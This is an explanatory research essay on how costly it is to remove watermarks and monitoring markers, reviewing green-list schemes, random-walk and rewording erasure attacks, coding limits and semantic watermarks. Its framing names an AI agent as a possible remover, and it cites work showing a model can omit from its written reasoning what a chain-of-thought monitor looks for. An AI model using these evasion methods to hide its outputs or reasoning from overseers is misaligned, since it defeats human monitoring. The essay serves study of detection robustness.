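# Monitoring signals an evasive agent cannot remove without losing performance

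## What it means for a marker to be inseparable from content

A marker is any signal that a detector looks for to learn where something came from or what an agent did. Someone may have added it deliberately, or the work itself may have left it behind. Examples include a watermark in text, which is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words; the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, when a monitor reads it for signs of cheating; and a login with a fake password that defenders left out for intruders. In each case, someone wants the content or the result of the task without the marker. This remover may be a student with an essay to hand in, a firm that trains its model on a rival's outputs, or the AI agent itself. How much protection a marker gives depends on what the remover loses by removing it.

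A violin can carry both a fully separable marker and an inseparable one. A serial number on a paper label inside the body is separable, because anyone can steam the label off without changing how the violin plays. An expert may also recognise the maker from how the thickness of the wood varies across the top. This variation exists only in the finished instrument and helps produce its tone, so planing it away changes the sound.

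A mark embedded deep in an object does not necessarily belong to the second class. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) describes how papermakers in Fabriano, around 1282, sewed a figure of twisted wire onto the mould. The sheet formed thinner over the wire, so the figure showed against the light. Nobody can remove such a figure without damaging the sheet. But the mark is still separable from good writing paper, because a mould without the wire makes equally good sheets, and a buyer who wants an unmarked sheet only has to get one of those.

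### Removal cost

Call an output acceptable if it does the task at least as well as the standard requires: an essay that earns the grade, a program that passes its tests. The removal cost is the best performance the remover could reach, minus the best it can reach while staying undetected:

$$C(\alpha) \;=\; \max_{a \in A} U(a) \;-\; \max_{a \in A,\; D(a) \le \alpha} U(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions available to the remover, given its models, money and time. $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ gets the task done, $D(a)$ is the probability that the detector flags it, and $\alpha$ is the highest detection probability the remover will accept. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when it ignores the detector, and at most 50% when it keeps its chance of detection to 1%. Then $C(0.01)$ is 30 percentage points. If the agent can instead find a way to complete 80% at a 1% chance of detection,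 $C(0.01)$ is zero, however well the designer hid the marker.

The set $A$ differs from one remover to the next. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, assume a remover whose own models are much weaker than the watermarked one. They point out that a remover with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked one. Such a remover could use its own model and avoid the watermark without losing any performance.

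In practice, $\alpha$ also has a lower bound set by the detector's false-positive rate, the share of unmarked or innocent cases that it flags. A remover who does not know the detector's secret key cannot expect their text to be flagged less often than innocent text.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition close to this formula. It assigns every response to a prompt a quality score between 0 and 1. An erasure attack succeeds if it turns a marked response into one that the detector no longer flags and that scores at least as high as the original. A looser version tolerates a fixed loss of quality, and the quality a given remover must sacrifice is roughly the smallest tolerance at which it succeeds. The paper's example of a mark with no security is a sentence at the end of each response stating that an AI model generated it. A detector can reliably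 find that sentence, but anyone can delete it.

### How a green-list watermark works

Better watermarks have no such detachable part. The standard example is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step it gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The scheme intervenes between the scores and the draw:

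1. A hash function, which is a fixed scrambling rule, converts the preceding token into a number, and that number seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. The scheme adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

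The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta = 2$. If two words fit equally well and only one of them is green, the model picks the green one about 88% of the time. Suppose the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 0.99. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the model still picks "Obama" about 93% of the time. The bonus therefore has a much larger effect where several words would fit than where only one would.

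To test a text, anyone who knows the hash rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green with a share $\gamma$ of the tokens on average. The z-score measures how far the actual count $G$, in a text of $T$ tokens, lies above that average, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

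Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 tokens in a 200-token text are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.07$, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.2$. A threshold of $z = 4$, which a text of this length reaches at just over 128 green tokens, has a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A detector using that threshold flags the text. Most watermarked text scores far above the threshold. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated news-like passages of about 200 tokens at $\delta = 2$, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

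The watermark in such a passage is a property of the tokens together rather than of any particular token. Li and colleagues compare it to the temperature of a warm gas, which no particular molecule carries. Light editing therefore does little to remove it. For a strict version of the scheme, which never allows a red token, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a remover who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 can create at most 400 red ones. The z-score is then still about 6.3, and erasing the mark requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens. However, that figure measures the amount of editing rather than the loss of quality. A remover who obtains a completely different text that is just as good has changed nearly every token without losing any quality.

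### The freedom that carries the mark

An inserted marker is one that somebody adds by choosing among outputs that would serve the task equally well. The green list works this way, as does the watermark now in commercial use on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key cannot affect the choice. Computer code carries less of the watermark than most prose does because much of it has to be exact.

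An inserted marker needs several acceptable outputs to choose from, and the remover can choose from the same outputs. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 acceptable answers, of which a given key flags 10. The watermarked model always returns one of the 10. An honest writer who is equally likely to produce any of the 1,000 sets off the detector 1% of the time. The other 990 answers do the task just as well, and the remover doesn't need to know which they are, because a random pick from all 1,000 escapes detection 99% of the time. If the remover can pick at random in this way, its removal cost at $\alpha = 0.01$ is zero.

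The designer could enlarge the flagged set. If the key flags 900 of the 1,000 answers, the remover can still choose from the other 100 without losing performance, while the detector flags 90% of honest writers. The remover loses performance only if the key flags all 1,000, and the detector then flags everyone who does the task well.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe the same dilemma in terms of edits. In their toy case, a model writes a string of tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most half the tokens, a remover can reach at least half of all possible strings; for ten tokens, that is 638 of 1,024. The watermark is removable unless the detector flags every string the remover can reach, but then it flags at least half of all random strings and its verdict is worthless. For real text and images, Zhang and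 colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what a remover can check and change, an efficient attack erases any watermark without loss of quality.

Removing the model's freedom to choose among outputs does not help the designer. If a prompt asks for the solution of a set of linear equations in a prescribed format, there is only one correct output, so a marked model that answers correctly gives the same output as an unmarked model or a careful student. The designer could add a mark only by making the answer wrong. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) contains a formal version of this limit. A distortion-free watermark leaves the probabilities of the model's outputs unchanged when averaged over the possible keys. If the model is deterministic, always giving the same output to the same prompt, any such watermark has zero statistical power, so the test cannot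 tell marked text from unmarked.

Most tasks lie between these extremes. The usual measure of where they fall is entropy, which expresses how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Watermarked samples printed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues show how entropy affects detection. A passage about the Bee Gees scored $z = 12.7$. A hockey bulletin full of fixed date and time formats scored 2.4, and a sports interview that the model appears to have reproduced from memory scored −1.1, so the detector missed both. It caught every sample in the highest-entropy three-quarters of their roughly 500 generations.

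A watermark can work with little freedom in the choice of tokens if the remover only makes random changes. Mazor and colleagues construct one that needs a single bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Given a cryptographic hardness assumption, it survives random replacement of nearly half the tokens. Random replacement is a weak attack, however, because it does not search for good alternatives. A whole sentence also allows more freedom than a token-by-token count suggests. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) concerns tasks with far fewer good answers than open-ended writing. On these tasks, detection of token-level watermarks fell sharply as output quality rose, while methods that choose among whole sequences did better. The variation among whole sequences leaves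 more room for a watermark, but it also gives the remover more alternatives.

### Inserted markers and inherent traces

If this problem has a solution, it is an inherent trace, a marker that nobody has to add because the agent must produce or use the thing being observed to do its task. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps, and an intruder may be unable to reach a server without trying a password. In such cases, the agent can't avoid the trace without giving up some of the result, even if the signal is not cleverly hidden.

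The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, reserving "watermarking" for signals that somebody deliberately embeds and "fingerprinting" for identification by a model's intrinsic characteristics. But whether a signal was deliberate does not quite determine how much performance is lost by removing it. Commercial AI-text detectors, for instance, look for habits of phrasing, and Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect. Nobody inserted that habit, so it counts as a fingerprint. Yet hardly any text needs the word, so a remover can delete it without losing performance, as with an inserted marker.

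The part of the output that the agent needs must also be the part that reveals its misconduct. If every good solution to a problem requires written steps, their presence does not distinguish a misbehaving agent from an honest one, and a monitor has to find the misconduct in the content of the steps. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still omit the influence that the monitor is meant to detect.

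Whether a marker holds up therefore depends first on who can choose the output. With a chatbot's watermark, the provider chooses the words first, but the user can rewrite them afterward. When a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are the person's own, and Anthropic notes that the few corrections may be too few to carry a detectable watermark. When the task determines the output, neither the provider nor the user has any choice.

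The remover needs to be able to tell good outputs from bad, because the 990 unflagged answers are of little use to someone who cannot recognise one. This is easy for prose, since the watermarked model itself can rate the candidates, as Zhang and colleagues observe. It is much harder for an intruder who can find out whether a password is genuine only by using it.

Another question is what the remover gave up by removing or avoiding the marker. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the things that can leave Claude's text without a detectable mark, but it gives no measure of how much worse the text becomes. Some experiments measure this loss. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained student models on a watermarked teacher's outputs and then cancelled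 the watermark the students had inherited. These students performed comparably on benchmarks to students that kept the watermark, so removing it caused almost no loss of performance.

A successful removal attack puts an upper bound on the performance loss needed to remove the marker. If one method loses two points on a benchmark, a remover who has that method needs to lose at most two points, and a better method may lose less. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the second maximum in the formula is taken over everything the remover could do, including untried methods. Showing that removal must reduce performance requires a reason why the task cannot be done as well without the marker.

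## Text watermarks and the proof that strong ones can be erased

In the best-known proof about text watermarks, Zhang and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, no watermark is strong. They call a watermark strong if no remover with limited computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. The remover does not need to know the secret key or which scheme the provider uses, and its models can be much weaker than the watermarked model. The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified kind of change, such as edits to a small share of the words.

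### What the theorem assumes

The assumptions are about two tools the remover can use. Zhang and colleagues call them oracles because the proof relies only on their outputs, not on how they work.

The quality oracle gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a quality score, $Q(x,y)$. It only needs to tell better responses from worse ones up to the watermarked model's level of quality. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption with the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it.

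The perturbation oracle takes a prompt and a response and returns a randomly altered response. In the text experiments it blanks out a short span and has a small unmarked model fill the gap. Most of its alterations may make the text worse. The theorem requires only that an altered version is at least as good as the one before with some probability $r$ above zero, and that repeated alterations can lead from any acceptable response to any other. (The walk must also not go round in a fixed cycle, which hardly matters in practice.)

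When a prompt has only one correct answer, this oracle can't find an alternative, but the answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues think that, more generally, alternative answers exist wherever a watermark is possible. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that a chain of small edits connects those alternatives.

### A random walk away from the key

In the proof, the remover starts from the marked response $y_0$ and queries the perturbation oracle for an altered version. If the quality oracle scores the new version at least as high as $y_0$, the remover keeps it and alters it next. Otherwise, the remover discards it and queries the perturbation oracle again. The remover stops after $t$ accepted alterations.

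Suppose a text has ten places where either of two words fits equally well, so there are 1,024 acceptable versions, and the key flags ten of them. Each alteration picks one of the ten places at random and flips a coin to choose the word there. After every place has been picked at least once, which takes about 29 alterations on average, coin flips have determined every word, so all 1,024 versions are equally likely, whichever one the walk started from. The probability that the remover's text is flagged is then 10 in 1,024, or about 1%. If the perturbation oracle proposes an unusable word half the time, the quality oracle rejects those proposals, and the walk needs about 59 proposals on average instead of 29.

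Under the assumptions, the same thing happens with real text. A long enough walk settles into a fixed distribution over the acceptable responses, called its stationary distribution. The number of steps it needs to get close is its mixing time. The stationary distribution depends on the two oracles, neither of which has any connection with the key, so the detector effectively can't distinguish the final response from one written by someone who never saw the marked text.

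The false-positive rate then limits what the detector can do. Zhang and colleagues define this rate strictly: for every fixed prompt and response, a randomly drawn key flags the response with a probability of at most $f$. If the walk ends within a distance $d$ of its stationary distribution, the remover escapes detection with a probability of at least

$$(1-f)(1-d)$$

The distance $d$ shrinks exponentially as the walk gets longer, so the remover's chance approaches $1-f$.

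The formal theorem guarantees about half as much, $(1-f)/2$, because it assumes mixing only among responses at or above the median quality of the marked model's output. It does not cover marked responses that start below the median. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the guaranteed success rate is 45%. If the walk also mixes at lower quality levels, the guarantee rises back toward $1-f$.

The number of alterations the remover must request is proportional to the walk's mixing time divided by $r$, so the attack is efficient only if the walk mixes quickly. The theorem does not specify the mixing time.

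The proof also needs a random key. A detector that looks for fixed habits of phrasing has no key, and it always flags certain texts. If every good response to some task contained the feature it detects, the walk could go on forever without reaching a text that isn't flagged. The theorem therefore covers markers inserted with a key, but does not rule out a detector that relies on an inherent trace.

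### Equal quality instead of equal meaning

The walk can change the meaning of the text because the quality oracle compares each version only with the prompt. A student who needs an essay that earns a certain grade can therefore end up with a different essay that earns the same grade.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how far a text can drift. The prompt asks whether a beginner is more likely than an expert to make important contributions to a field. The watermarked essay opens by restating that claim. After the walk, it opens by claiming that "the beginner is king", followed by a stray quotation mark, and goes on to discuss that instead. The new essay is still a passable answer to the prompt, but it is not a paraphrase of the original.

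This gives the remover much more freedom than a paraphraser has. In earlier work, paraphrases often left stretches of the original intact or made the text worse. Even with the detector and its secret key, the remover in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) often lost content. Of its rewrites, 85.4% escaped detection, but fewer than half of those preserved at least 90% of the content.

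### Why better models may help the remover

Zhang and colleagues expect watermarks to become harder to defend as models improve, and they illustrate why with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has $N$ good responses, and a hash function gives each one an effectively random number between 1 and $2^{256}$. The user adds to the prompt a requirement that the response's hash be below $2^{256}/N$. Each good response meets this requirement with probability $1/N$, so on average one of them does. A model that follows the prompt has to return that response, so the watermarking key can't affect which response it gives.

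When $N$ is large, the chance that exactly one response meets the condition in any single attempt is about 37%, and the chance that none does is about the same. In the thought experiment, the user can therefore vary the hash and search for the right value of $N$.

In November 2023, models could not evaluate even simple hash functions. A model that runs code now can, but the scheme is still impractical because the model would have to generate roughly $N$ good responses to find the qualifying one by trial and error. For an essay, $N$ is astronomically large. The thought experiment is more useful for illustrating a trend. Each extra condition the user sets, if the model can meet it without doing the task worse, leaves the model less freedom in choosing a response, and the watermark depends on that freedom.

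### The original test

The first test of the random walk used models that are now several generations old. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, wrote 200-token continuations of news articles under three watermarking schemes, and T5, a small model, altered them. The quality oracle was a reward model, trained to predict human preferences. GPT-3.5 or a grammar corrector handled small errors that the reward model missed.

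| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram (one green list for the whole text) | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
| EXP (distortion-free) | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

In the last column, a comparison counts +1 if GPT-4 strongly preferred the altered text, −1 if it strongly preferred the original, and 0 otherwise. A score of −0.088 means strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the altered text by about 9 per 100 comparisons. This small difference could understate the loss in quality, because slight preferences count as zero and a mild, consistent decline would not show. The averages also cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

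Zhang and colleagues ran the walk until the average z-score fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. But if the average is only just below the threshold, a detector set there still catches a good share of the texts, perhaps close to half. The team expected longer walks to push the scores lower.

A control experiment showed that the weak remover could not have produced text of this quality without the walk. When T5 wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked Llama text every time. Longer texts also did not help the detector much. The z-score of untouched marked text kept rising with length, but the score after the walk levelled off.

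An image version of the attack, which repainted small random squares, also removed two image watermarks. GPT-4's comparison scores were −0.088 and −0.138.

### Sandcastles in the Storm

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether walks mix and quality oracles work in practice, then measured how often the complete attack succeeded. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B to generate 270 watermarked texts under the green list and two schemes that take more account of context, SIR and Adaptive. They altered the texts in seven ways, from swapping single words to rewriting the whole document.

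To test mixing, they took two starting responses to the same prompt, ran a walk of 100 to 1,000 steps from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the other 53.

This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but much weaker evidence that the watermarks survived. Full mixing is enough to erase a mark, but a remover can succeed with less. An essay can lose most of the word choices that carried a green-list signal and still be easy to trace because it keeps its argument. About a quarter of the attacks in the same study erased the mark.

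The results on quality oracles are more damaging to the attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested automated judges against human comparisons of 795 altered texts with their originals. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of its verdicts that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, and which is 100% for a perfect judge. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o further trained for the task, reached 77.4%. Llama-3.1-70B, the model that had written the marked texts, reached 66.9%, which is evidence against the suggestion that a marked model can serve as its own quality oracle. GPT-4o was too expensive for long walks, so the attacks used a reward model that scored 69.8%.

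These errors accumulate. If each accepted alteration has a 1% chance of doing damage that the judge misses, a 150-step walk has about a 22% chance of avoiding all such damage.

Across all combinations of scheme and method, the attacks removed the mark from 26.1% of texts. For each combination, human raters compared up to 20 of the successfully attacked texts with the originals and judged only about 40% to be at least as good. The success rate falls to 10.5% if only those texts count as successes.

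That average includes methods that no informed remover would choose. Swapping single words never worked against Adaptive, for example, and those zeros pull the figure down. Removal cost depends on the best method available, and the best results for each scheme were considerably higher:

| Scheme | Most successful method | Mark removed | Rated at least as good | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Refilling short spans | 32.4% | 14 of 20 | 22.7% |
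| SIR | Rewriting single sentences | 74.7% | 13 of 20 | 48.6% |
| Adaptive | Rewriting the whole document | 45.2% | 8 of 20 | 18.1% |

These figures are rough because each row covers 20 texts and there were only ten volunteer raters in all. Still, the original test also used the method of refilling short spans, and raters accepted 70% of that method's successful results on the green list, so the two studies are closer on quality than their headlines suggest. They may not be far apart on removal either, since many texts could still have been detectable with the original average of 1.63. A person removing a watermark can also read the altered text and reject it if it is bad, which no automated judge in the study did reliably.

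### Islands of good text

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small edits connect all the good responses. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. A walk from one to the other has to pass through mixtures of the two, and most of these would be muddled. If the quality oracle rejects every muddled version, there may be no path between some good responses that stays above the required quality.

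The objection is sound, but a remover does not need to cross between islands of good responses. There are many ways to tell the *Star Wars* story, and a given key flags few of them. Suppose the good responses form $K$ islands and the walk mixes fully within the island where it starts. Even if the key influenced which island that is, the detector flags the final text with probability at most $K$ times the false-positive rate, which follows from adding up the chance of a false positive over all the islands. With ten islands and a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, that is at most 3 in 10,000.

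Islands protect a watermark only if there are very many of them and the key determines which island a text is on. A designer would have to put the mark into something like the plot, which small edits cannot change without making the story worse along the way. A remover who can replace the whole plot at once, or who tolerates a few bad drafts in between, would still escape. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that larger edits or temporary drops in quality might reconnect the islands.

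These results contradict the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the theorem's assumptions typically hold in practice, at least for the editing models and judges of 2024 and early 2025 and for walks of a few hundred steps. They don't contradict the theorem itself, which describes what follows if the assumptions hold. Some of the obstacles are likely to shrink. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that cheap reasoning models could judge text well enough to sustain an attack. Their slowest method took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for a 100-step walk, and faster hardware would shorten that.

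Slow mixing is different because a remover can try to fix it by changing more of the text at each step. Writing a new response from scratch is the largest possible step and mixes immediately, but only a remover who doesn't need the marked text can do this without losing quality.

### Rewriting with newer models

Experiments from 2026 replace the long walk with one or a few complete rewrites. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of that year, reword marked answers while preserving their meaning. Before rewording, their own variant of the green list detected 99.4% of 200-token texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Afterward it detected fewer than 10%, even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100. None of the schemes they tested remained reliably detectable. Replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms did far less damage, and most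 schemes still detected over 85% of the texts that were long enough.

This experiment answers a different question from the stronger test that Harel-Canada and colleagues left open. A model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the marked answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna could surely have written better ones without seeing them, so it trivially loses no performance by removing the mark. The result does not depend on recent progress, since the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo also pushed detection of their variant below 10%. The experiment shows that marks in the choice of words do not survive competent rewording, but not that a weak remover can strip the mark from a strong model's best work, which is the harder case that the theorem covers.

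A designer can respond by making the mark stronger so that more of it survives, but the model then performs worse for honest users. In the same study, an unmarked model solved 81.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the model with a standard green list solved 75.6%. On a set of programming tasks, the strong setting of the new variant lowered the success rate from 54.9% to 50.0%, while a slightly weaker setting lowered it only to 53.7%.

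Some newer watermarks survive paraphrasing better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three kinds that remained detectable after three successive paraphrases. Their AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, was between 0.80 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. One of the three fell to 0.60 when a model summarised the text and then expanded the summary. Even with an AUC of 0.87, a detector may catch few marked texts if it has to avoid accusing innocent writers, which is why Luan and colleagues report the share of texts caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

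*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) tests watermarks against a remover who reads a watermark's published design before choosing how to attack it. Every existing scheme in the comparison fails against this remover. The paper's own design takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It loses about half of its signal, compared with two thirds for the best alternative. The new watermark is stronger but still weak, and these figures don't measure how much quality the remover's text loses.

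Zhang and colleagues themselves see good uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping generated text out of training data or making casual cheating less convenient.

### How many bits a remover has to change

The random-walk theorem gives no figure for how much of a marked output the remover must change. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) derive one for watermarks based on codes in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. In such a scheme, the key determines a codeword, a string of symbols that the generator hides in its output. The detector extracts a string from a suspect output and decides whether it is an altered codeword.

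If the symbols come from an alphabet of size $q$, no such scheme can reliably survive independent changes to more than a share

$$1-\frac{1}{q}$$

of them. For bits, where $q = 2$, the limit is one half. For an alphabet of four symbols it is three quarters.

In the proof, the remover replaces every symbol with one drawn at random from the alphabet. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability $1/q$, so on average the remover changes a share $1-1/q$ of the string. The result is a random string with no connection to the key. The detector must treat such a string as unmarked to keep its false-positive rate low, so it can't also detect the watermark after this much change. This is the random-walk argument with all the mixing done in one step, and it needs no quality oracle.

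Loosening the requirements does not change the limit. Beyond it, even a detector allowed to wrongly flag up to half of all random strings will miss about half of the altered codewords, which is no better than guessing.

Below the limit, a simple scheme works. The key is a random string of 1,000 bits that also serves as the codeword, and the detector flags any string that differs from it in at most 450 places. If a remover flips 400 bits of the codeword, the detector still flags the result. An unrelated random string differs from the key in about 500 places, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the detector flags it less than once in 1,000 cases. Francati and colleagues use a construction of this type to prove that their limit is exact. The scheme is not a practical watermark, because a language model cannot write sensible text that spells out an arbitrary string of bits.

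The limit counts changed symbols and does not measure quality. Its practical effect on someone trying to remove the watermark therefore depends on how hard it is to scramble half the hidden bits without spoiling the output. Francati and colleagues say this usually takes extensive editing in text, but they found that one ordinary operation could be enough for images.

They tested an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, which works inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator starts from 16,384 numbers, and the watermark sets the sign of each according to one bit of a codeword. The detector works backward from the finished picture to estimate these numbers. Even for an untouched picture, it gets only about 90% of the signs right, and an error-correcting decoder corrects the rest.

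Most forms of damage left the mark in place. Blur, noise and colour changes flipped at most 26% of the signs, even when they visibly degraded the picture. Heavy JPEG compression flipped 32%, but the decoder reduced the error to 10%. When Francati and colleagues trimmed a narrow border and enlarged the picture to its original size, however, about half the signs flipped. In more than 1,000 cases, the decoder never recovered the codeword. The pictures looked almost the same as before, although nobody measured the loss of quality except by eye.

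The test illustrates the limit but does not quite confirm it, because the proof concerns independent random changes and cropping moves the whole picture in an orderly way. A detector that estimated and reversed the crop might recover much of the pattern, which would be impossible after truly random flips. Also, the detailed error measurements are for the decoder, and the original watermark has a separate detector that tolerates more damage.

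In the example that Francati and colleagues analyse most closely, 48.07% of the 16,384 signs had flipped, about 316 fewer than half. The standard deviation for an unrelated pattern is 64, so a provider who had kept the original codeword could still have seen a match almost five standard deviations better than chance. Such a match occurs by accident about 4 times in 10 million, which is rare enough for checking one suspected picture but not for searching through billions.

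## Watermarks placed in the meaning of a text

The random walk can leave the remover with a different essay, which many removers cannot accept. Someone who copies a generated news report needs its facts to stay the same, and a consultant who has already shown a client the findings of a generated analysis cannot change them. Both can still reword the text, which erases most marks in the choice of words. A semantic watermark puts the mark in the meaning instead, so any text with the same content should still carry it.

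### Selecting sentences by meaning

The basic method resembles the green list, with sentences in place of tokens. Diaa and colleagues describe how SemStamp, a scheme from 2024, works:

1. An encoder, which is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, places each sentence at a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The scheme divides this space into eight regions.
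3. Before each new sentence, the secret key and the region of the preceding sentence determine which two of the eight regions are valid.
4. The language model writes candidate sentences until one of them falls in a valid region, and the scheme keeps that one.

Suppose a model is writing a story set in a harbour during a storm. The next sentence could be "The ferry did not leave until morning" or "The passengers slept in the terminal". If only the second falls in a valid region, the model uses that one. A remover may change it to "Everyone spent the night in the terminal building", but this means nearly the same thing, so it will probably fall in the same region.

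The detector divides a suspect text into sentences, encodes them and counts how many fall in valid regions. An unmarked sentence has about a one in four chance of doing so. In a text of 10 sentences, chance would give 2.5 valid ones with a standard deviation of 1.37, so 8 valid sentences give a z-score of about 4.0. That is as strong as 128 green tokens out of 200, but it rests on only ten observations, so losing two or three of them would weaken the evidence greatly.

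### Selecting whole outputs without distortion

SemStamp favours some meanings over others and slightly lowers the quality of the text. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) avoids this by making the selection distortion-free. The scheme generates $N$ complete outputs for the same prompt and gives each one a code. Random planes divide the space of meanings into regions, and the code records which side of each plane the output lies on. Twelve planes allow up to 4,096 codes. The secret key gives every code $c$ a fixed score $F(c)$ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.

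Simply returning the output with the highest score would distort the model's behaviour. Suppose the model writes three stories about a lighthouse keeper. In two of them she finds a message in a bottle, and these share a code. In the other she repairs the lamp. Each code has an even chance of the higher score, so users would get the lamp story half the time, although a random pick would return it only a third of the time. The scheme therefore chooses the code with the largest value of

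$$\frac{\log F(c)}{n_c}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of candidates with that code, and then picks one of those candidates at random. Averaged over possible keys, a code wins with probability $n_c/N$. The lamp story comes out a third of the time, and every candidate has the same chance of reaching the user.

The detector encodes a suspect output and looks up its score. Unmarked outputs score one half on average, and marked outputs score higher. A single output gives limited evidence because a marked output is one of $N$ ordinary candidates. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary outputs, the chance that it would flag at least one of 32 candidates is at most 32%, so it can catch at most 32% of marked outputs. Combining several outputs from the same source helps. When Yossef and colleagues tested the scheme on images with 32 candidates each, the AUC was 0.920 for one image and rounded to 1.000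 for sets of ten. They also tested sound clips, but not text.

### Which meanings were free

Yossef and colleagues argue that a watermark placed in an output's meaning should be hard to remove because an attacker doesn't know where it is. The prompt fixes some of the meaning and the model chooses the rest at random. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell which parts came from the prompt. If a picture shows two women with umbrellas outside a bakery, the prompt may have asked for the umbrellas, the bakery or both. An attacker who changes details at random risks altering something the prompt asked for.

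This works against a stranger who finds the picture online, but not against a student who wrote the prompt and so knows exactly what the assignment requires. Even the stranger may not need to know what the prompt asked for, because how much a remover loses by changing the output depends on what they need from it. A blogger who wants any picture of people in the rain can replace the bakery whether or not the original user asked for it.

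One experiment shows how much the mark depends on an image's content. An image editor replaced the main subject, the scene or the action in pictures from 180 prompts. A detector set to flag 20% of unmarked images flagged 22% to 23% of the edited marked images and 17% to 22% of unmarked images edited in the same way. With 60 pictures for each type of edit, that is not a meaningful difference, so the edits had removed the mark. After an edit that only tidied the background, the detector still caught 94.7% of the images it had caught before. These were ordinary edits, and Yossef and colleagues did not test a remover who deliberately targets the encoder or the detector.

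### The number of meanings sets a limit

How well could any semantic watermark do against a remover who may reword freely but must keep the meaning? Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, derive the lowest possible miss rate, which is the share of marked texts that escape detection. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every text has exactly one of $K$ meanings, where a meaning belongs to the whole text and not to a word or sentence.
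- The remover can replace a text with any other text of the same meaning, and the detector succeeds only if it would flag all of them.
- For every possible human text, a random key flags that text, or any rewording of it, with a probability of at most $f$.
- The marked model's distribution over texts, $P$, differs from the unmarked model's, $Q$, by at most a permitted distortion $\varepsilon$.

If $P_k$ is the probability that the marked model writes a text with meaning $k$, the lowest miss rate is

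$$\min_{P:\;D(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(P_k-f,\;0)$$

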